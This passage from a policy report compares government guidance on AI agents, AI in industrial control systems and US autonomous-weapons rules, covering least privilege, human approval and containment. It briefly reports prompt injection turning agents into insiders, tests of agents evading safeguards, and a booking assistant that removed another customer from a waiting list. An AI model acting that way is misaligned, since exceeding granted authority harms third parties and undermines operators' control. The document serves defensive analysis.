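The agencies recommend deploying agents with little access and adding more in stages. Organisations should use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to reduce it after failures. But the agencies also write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". An organisation following this guidance therefore cannot treat good test results as proof that an agent is ready for more authority.

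### The documents side by side

| Document | Date | Main audience | Legal force | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC principles | August 2022, updated May 2024 | Anyone building or running machine learning | Guidance | Machine learning |
| International guidelines | November 2023 | Providers of AI systems | Guidance | Machine learning, including LLMs |
| NSA advice | April 2024 | Organisations running another company's system, especially in defence | Guidance | AI systems on private infrastructure |
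| UK government code | January 2025 | Developers, operators and those in charge of data | Voluntary code | AI systems, including generative AI |
| ANSSI and BSI paper | August 2025 | System architects, operators and authorities | Guidance | LLM systems |
| ETSI standard | December 2025 | Developers, operators and those in charge of data | Voluntary European Standard | AI systems, including generative AI |
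| *Careful adoption* | April and May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Guidance | Mainly LLM agents |

| Document | Permitted uses | The model's privileges | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC principles | Any, with safeguards in proportion to the risk | Rules outside the model can limit its effect | One option for the designer |
| International guidelines | Tasks that suit AI | "Appropriate" limits on actions | Users confirm before sending sensitive data to outside services |
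| NSA advice | Any within the organisation's tolerance for risk | Mostly limits on who can reach the model | A person as a fail-safe for new versions |
| UK government code and ETSI standard | Any, after an assessment | Only what the function requires | Designers should make oversight possible |
| ANSSI and BSI paper | Includes critical decisions | Only what the system needs | Supervision of critical decisions |
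| *Careful adoption* | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | The minimum, checked at every request | Before high-impact actions |

The biggest change is that the six agencies now also advise on which tasks to give an agent. Before 2026, the agencies mostly left that choice to organisations and advised them on how to carry out the task safely.

The agencies' view of the threat also changed. In 2024, they recommended that two people approve any access to a model's weights, because an outsider might steal the model. In 2026, they recommend that several agents and a person agree before an agent takes a high-stakes action. They warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent as an insider with legitimate access to the organisation's data and defences.

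The change was uneven. The NCSC suggested rules outside the model in 2022, and its posts of August 2023 warned about models that could make payments, yet the joint advice of 2024 concentrated on the weights again. That was probably sensible for its readers, who ran valuable models on their own machines and may not have connected them to many other systems. The 2026 guidance still covers the older concerns of poisoned training data and compromised components, although a poisoned model is more dangerous when it can act.

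### Low-risk tasks and high-stakes controls

The 2026 guidance appears contradictory. The agencies say to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, temporary credentials for privileged ones, and tests of whether agents can evade safeguards in sensitive systems. An organisation that followed the first instruction would seem to have little use for the others.

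A low-risk task can involve a high-impact action. For example, installing a routine update may require restarting a server that a whole hospital depends on. The agencies recommend controls that keep an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself. One such control is to have the agent ask a person before restarting the server.

The advice also allows for change over time. The agencies tell organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency "until" security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. On this reading, the restriction to low-risk tasks is a starting point, and the stronger controls prepare organisations for later stages. These controls are also useful to organisations that already use agents for riskier tasks. The agencies note at the start of the guidance that agents support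 mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, so some readers presumably need to make an existing high-stakes system safer.

The agencies' announcements leave unclear how strict the limit is. The Australian Signals Directorate and the NCSC repeat the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks. CISA and the NSA omit it and emphasize other measures, such as monitoring and oversight. This is weak evidence of disagreement, since all the agencies put their names to the full document. But an American manager who read only the CISA and NSA announcements would not learn about the limit.

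"Low-risk" could describe a task before or after the organisation adds safeguards. For example, a payment assistant might have limits in code that cap the largest possible theft at £1,200. The agencies' advice excludes this assistant if they mean the risk before safeguards, because moving a customer's money is risky. If they mean the risk after safeguards, almost any task can qualify once it has enough of them, so restricting models to low-risk tasks excludes very little.

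A workable compromise is to count only the safeguards that would still work if the model misbehaved. The payment cap would count, but the model's training and the customer's attention to approval prompts would not. By this test, the assistant might qualify as low-risk for a customer who could bear the loss of £1,200. It would still be hard to call its work "non-sensitive", because it reads bank transactions, which are sensitive however small its payments are. Following the guidance literally therefore means keeping agents out of customers' accounts for now.

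### Is the advice too strict or too vague?

Taken literally, the limit rules out many of the uses that make agents attractive. The agencies see agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks, but ordinary software can often do those tasks more cheaply and predictably. An organisation that follows the advice to consider alternatives first may find few tasks left for an agent. The tasks that need a model's flexibility, such as handling an unusual complaint, tend to be harder to define and involve more sensitive information.

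Linux Pro Magazine's *Security for LLM Agents* quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier on prompt injection: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." His statement supports a strict approach, although he was not responding to the 2026 guidance. The best models have become much harder to attack, but none is guaranteed to resist every injection. An organisation that cannot reliably contain an agent is safer with a simple rule against high-risk tasks than with complicated safeguards that it may implement badly.

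Syrko Kulas of Cyberagentur, Germany's federal agency for cyber security innovation, argues that organisations must treat agents as security-critical from the outset because they can trigger actions as well as recommend them. This fits the procurement case, where a component thought to be minor proved very important. It also suggests that organisations should check what an agent can access even when they call its task low-risk.

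A stronger criticism is that the guidance is vague. The agencies do not define "low-risk", and they list more than a hundred recommended practices without ranking them. Some practices set firm limits, such as checking every request at a policy decision point. Others, such as arranging the prompt so that the organisation's instructions take priority or having a second agent check new tasks against policy, depend on a model behaving well. The agencies recommend using many layers so that protection does not depend on any one of them. But a small company with time for only five measures could choose five that all fail against the same injected text.

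The NCSC's shorter test, in the summary that New Business reprinted, is that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The same summary describes advanced AI systems as notoriously difficult to interpret, so an organisation that insisted on fully understanding an agent would never deploy one. Containment is a more practical standard because a tester can check whether an agent's limits hold by trying to exceed them.

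### Do organisations follow it?

Cybersecurity Dive reported that businesses were rushing to adopt AI tools when the guidance came out. Many seem to build them in ways the agencies advise against. According to *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security company NCC Group, many applications let a single model run any available function in any context. NCC Group recommends changing what the model can do based on the data it is reading. In Wu and colleagues' survey, few developers logged their agents' actions.

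When the UK government consulted on its plan for a code and a standard on AI security, 80 per cent of respondents supported the plan, and each principle had the support of between 83 and 90 per cent. But supporting a voluntary rule doesn't commit anyone to following it, and people who answer such a consultation probably care about AI security more than most.

None of this measures whether organisations changed anything because of the 2026 guidance. The agencies ask them to put containment ahead of efficiency, even though efficiency is often the reason for using an agent. The guidance carries no penalty for refusing. It may have more effect through insurers, regulators and large customers, who can demand evidence of particular controls. The ETSI standard gives them wording for such demands, although its rule on permissions is much less detailed than the 2026 measures.

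### Advice since May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's advice of August 2026 concerns an assistant that got round a gym's booking rules, a case that fits awkwardly with the low-risk limit. Booking a gym class is a low-risk, non-sensitive task, yet the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list because the gym's system let it change records unrelated to its user. Organisations therefore have to assess an agent's authority as well as its task. Website operators have to do the same for agents they did not build, but the spring guidance gives them little help because it was written mainly for organisations that build or run agents.

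The FCA was more permissive in the autumn and did not limit financial firms' agents to low-risk tasks. A British bank therefore has NCSC advice to keep agents away from sensitive work, but its regulator accepts agents moving money if the bank can defend its controls.

The guidance differs partly because the two bodies address different audiences. The NCSC advises organisations of every kind, many of which have no specialist security staff. The FCA supervises firms that already have to manage fraud and refund unauthorised payments. A bank that departs from the NCSC's advice should be able to show that it has protections an ordinary organisation lacks, such as payment caps that its own testers have tried and failed to exceed.

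Neither the FCA's expectations nor the general guidance on agents deals in detail with machinery, where a wrong command can injure someone. The six agencies refer readers to separate principles from CISA for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

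## Industrial control and military systems

A waterworks depends on operational technology (OT) to read chlorine levels, run pumps and open valves. NIST's definition also covers systems that control a building's heating or unlock its doors.

If a controller adds too much chlorine to the water, people may drink it before anyone notices, and that can't be undone the way an office assistant's deletion of the wrong file usually can. Controllers also act many times a minute, so a fault can spread through a plant faster than an operator can work out what is wrong.

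Engineers dealt with this problem long before language models existed by building separate safety systems. If the pressure in a boiler passes a set limit, for example, a safety system with its own sensor and simple fixed logic cuts off the fuel, whatever the main controller is doing. Many industrial plants already have this kind of deterministic safeguard, which banks have to build around a payment assistant. But a safety system covers only the hazards its designers foresaw, and it will not stop a model from wearing out a pump by running it badly within the permitted range.

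### The 2025 principles for operational technology

CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. They state that in operational technology, LLMs and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", meaning decisions about physical safety, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently and can invent plausible but false data.

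This position allows LLMs elsewhere in a plant, but it can be hard to tell which decisions affect safety. For example, postponing a pump's maintenance is a safety decision if the pump keeps a tank from overflowing, even though it looks like a scheduling decision. The same document also advises operators more broadly to limit AI's active control of equipment when there is no human in the loop, which helps with such cases.

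The agencies use a standard map of industrial networks, the Purdue Model, which runs from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models trained on sensor data typically work at levels 0 to 3. LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. A waterworks that followed the advice might use an LLM like this:

1. Conventional controllers run the pumps.
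2. The plant's network pushes a copy of the readings through a one-way link to a staging area, which keeps a record of each transfer.
3. The LLM reads the copy on the business network and recommends running pump 3 more slowly.
4. An engineer checks the recommendation against something the model did not supply, such as a separate vibration sensor or the sound of the pump.
5. If the engineer agrees, they make the change through the plant's ordinary procedure.

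The agencies prefer this arrangement because it gives the AI system no lasting access to the plant. An attacker who hijacks the model through hidden text has no network route from the model to the pump. The model still has some authority through the engineer, who may act on bad advice, so the fourth step is as important as the one-way link.

The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." People can meet that responsibility only if the system doesn't wear them out. Suppose a machine shows signs of a coming fault on one day in 1,000, and a model detects 95 per cent of real faults but raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of normal days. Over 1,000 days it will raise about 21 alarms, about 20 of them false. The agencies tell operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real faults, and warn that alarm errors distract staff and can lead to further mistakes.

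Operators also need a way to run the plant without the AI. The agencies recommend failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to switch. They add that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. A manual fallback may therefore not work if nobody has practised it for years.

A plant can also acquire a model without deliberately choosing to, because some suppliers now build AI into their devices. Some of those devices need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise operators to demand details of such features and the ability to switch them off.

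### Advice for others and rules for themselves

The OT principles state that they impose no requirements, so a waterworks can ignore them, though it still has to obey safety law. Defence and intelligence bodies also write binding rules for their own staff. The NSA, for example, helped write the OT principles and the spring 2026 guidance on agents, but as part of the US Department of Defense it also has to follow the department's directives.

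Binding rules may still constrain a defence department less than the operational technology (OT) principles constrain a waterworks owner. The department can rewrite its own rules or exempt itself from them, whereas the owner did not write the OT principles and cannot change them.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to weapons regardless of the software they run. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

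The design of both kinds must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise the judgment earlier, by deciding to activate a weapon in a particular place for a particular time. The more concrete requirements include:

- The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator.
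- Its controls must show what the system is doing and give trained operators a clear way to turn functions on and off.
- The department must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

The first requirement resembles a payment cap, since it limits what can go wrong without relying on every decision being right.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons at each of two reviews, one before formal development and one before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. If a weapon used a frequently updated model, how often it needed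 a new review would depend largely on which changes counted as substantial.

Some weapons do not need the senior review but must meet the directive's other requirements:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles in the same way, again only against objects
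- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone's radio

The directive does not apply at all to some other systems, including mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

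The exclusion of systems that are not weapons may matter most for language models. Target-finding software inside a semi-autonomous weapon is covered, but a model that reads intelligence reports in an office and suggests what to bomb may not be, even if officers nearly always accept its suggestions. A list of the model's permissions would show only that it can write reports. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that treating the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition.

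In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not remove the separate requirement for human judgment.

### The 2024 framework and its prohibited uses

The directive covers weapons, but defence and intelligence agencies also use AI to watch people, write reports and advise decision-makers. In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for these wider uses alongside National Security Memorandum 25. The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to do certain things, such as:

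- track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights
- infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff who are responsible for the estimates
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
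- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

Some of these prohibitions were absolute, while others allowed the use if the agency added a safeguard. For instance, an agency could use AI to help estimate casualties if a trained person took responsibility. For permitted high-impact uses, the framework set minimum practices such as testing and risk assessment. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those practices but not the prohibitions.

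### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The 2024 framework was the earlier memorandum's companion, so it has presumably lapsed too, although NSPM-11 does not name it. NSPM-11 orders a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days. It also bars agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. This overlaps with part of the old list, but NSPM-11 has no rules as specific as the old ones on casualty estimates or nuclear decisions. Other laws and policies may still cover those.

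The memorandum also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be current. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and the newer "agentic warfare".

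Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC is more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy lip service. The memorandum still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it holds commanders accountable, but most of the detail depends on policies that it requires others to write.

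Written rules did not guarantee compliance. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes a congressional watchdog's October report in which officials said the Pentagon's AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow its own guidelines. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February.

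The administration has also tried to stop suppliers from setting limits. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 goes further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

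This requirement makes sense because a commander can't rely on a system that a company might switch off in the middle of a battle. But a supplier's ability to refuse also served as a partial check from outside the chain of command. If companies should not provide that check, Congress or the courts could, and the Senate panel's vote is a step in that direction.

The Pentagon does not appear to have a public policy specifically on language-model agents. Its "Accelerated Mission Software" guidance, which took effect on 8 September, sets procedures for the related subject of AI-assisted software development (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Directive 3000.09 does not cover an agent that orders spare parts or schedules aircraft, because such an agent is not a weapon, but a mistake by one could ground a squadron. Meanwhile, the department is moving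 ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, for which an internal memo set near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

International rules will take longer. UN talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to hold further discussions and develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Negotiators also lack a shared definition of these weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March.

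### What the rules limit

| Rules | What they mainly limit | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| OT principles | The model's connections to the plant, and its role in safety decisions | The plant's owner, within safety law |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Where and when a weapon may attack, and which weapons enter service | The deputy secretary of defense, for the senior review |
| 2024 framework (apparently rescinded) | Particular uses of AI | An agency's chief AI officer, for the minimum practices only |

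The operational technology (OT) principles come closest to limiting permissions. Under them, a model at a waterworks can recommend a change to a pump but has no connection that would let it make the change. A tester can check this by trying to send a command from the business network.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 lets an approved weapon choose its own targets within set limits. Testers can check whether the weapon stays inside its permitted area, but they cannot check in the same way whether a commander's judgment was "appropriate". For that, the directive relies on training, legal review and three senior officials. The 2024 US framework for AI in national security mostly restricted which decisions an agency could hand to AI, and left the agency to decide what access a system should have.

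Exceptions also work differently in industry and the military. A plant owner who ignores the advice may face a safety regulator or a lawsuit, while the officials who can waive the military review work for the department that wants the weapon. Those officials know far more than an outsider about how urgent the need is, but they are also under pressure to grant the waiver.

### Is delay itself a danger?

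The military case against waiting for human approval is clearest in defence. A missile travelling at 800 metres a second and detected 20 kilometres away arrives in 25 seconds, which is less time than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically needed to judge one request on the best approval screen. If 20 drones will arrive together in a minute, an operator who considers them one at a time has only three seconds for each.

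Operators who are in doubt can often shut down a power station, but a ship under attack has no such safe state, because refusing to fire may get the crew killed. Directive 3000.09 acknowledges this by stating that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". The usual rule of refusing any action that nobody has approved is therefore poorly suited to a ship's defences.

Critics reply that speed can make human control a formality. At a hearing in Washington in September, they warned that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If an officer has three seconds to approve each target, the software is in practice making the decision. Reviewing such a system as an autonomous weapon would be more honest than counting the officer's click as human judgment. An enemy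 can also exploit the speed by using decoys to make a weapon fire at the wrong thing before anyone intervenes.

The argument from speed is strong for the defensive weapons that the directive excuses from senior review. These weapons fire at objects, protect a particular place or vehicle, and have an operator who can stop them. The argument is much weaker for a model that helps choose buildings for tomorrow's air strike, because an extra hour of checking will usually do little harm and a mistake may kill civilians.

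The need for speed is a reason not to require human approval of every shot, but weapons can still have automatic limits. Ordinary code can confirm in a fraction of a second that a target is inside a permitted area. Industrial safety systems similarly leave the fastest decisions to the simplest equipment. But code that compares coordinates cannot distinguish a tank from an ambulance. If a weapon has to make that distinction, a model must interpret the image, and the only fixed limits on its mistakes are the area, the time and the number of shots that the commander allowed.

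Officials also use "delay" to mean slow adoption. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Forces that wait months for a defence their enemy can already overcome may lose lives. But reviewing a weapon before it enters service does not slow its reactions in battle, so the 25-second missile is no reason to skip the review. The 2023 directive already has a waiver for real emergencies, and filling the oversight office's seven empty posts might shorten some waits without removing any checks.
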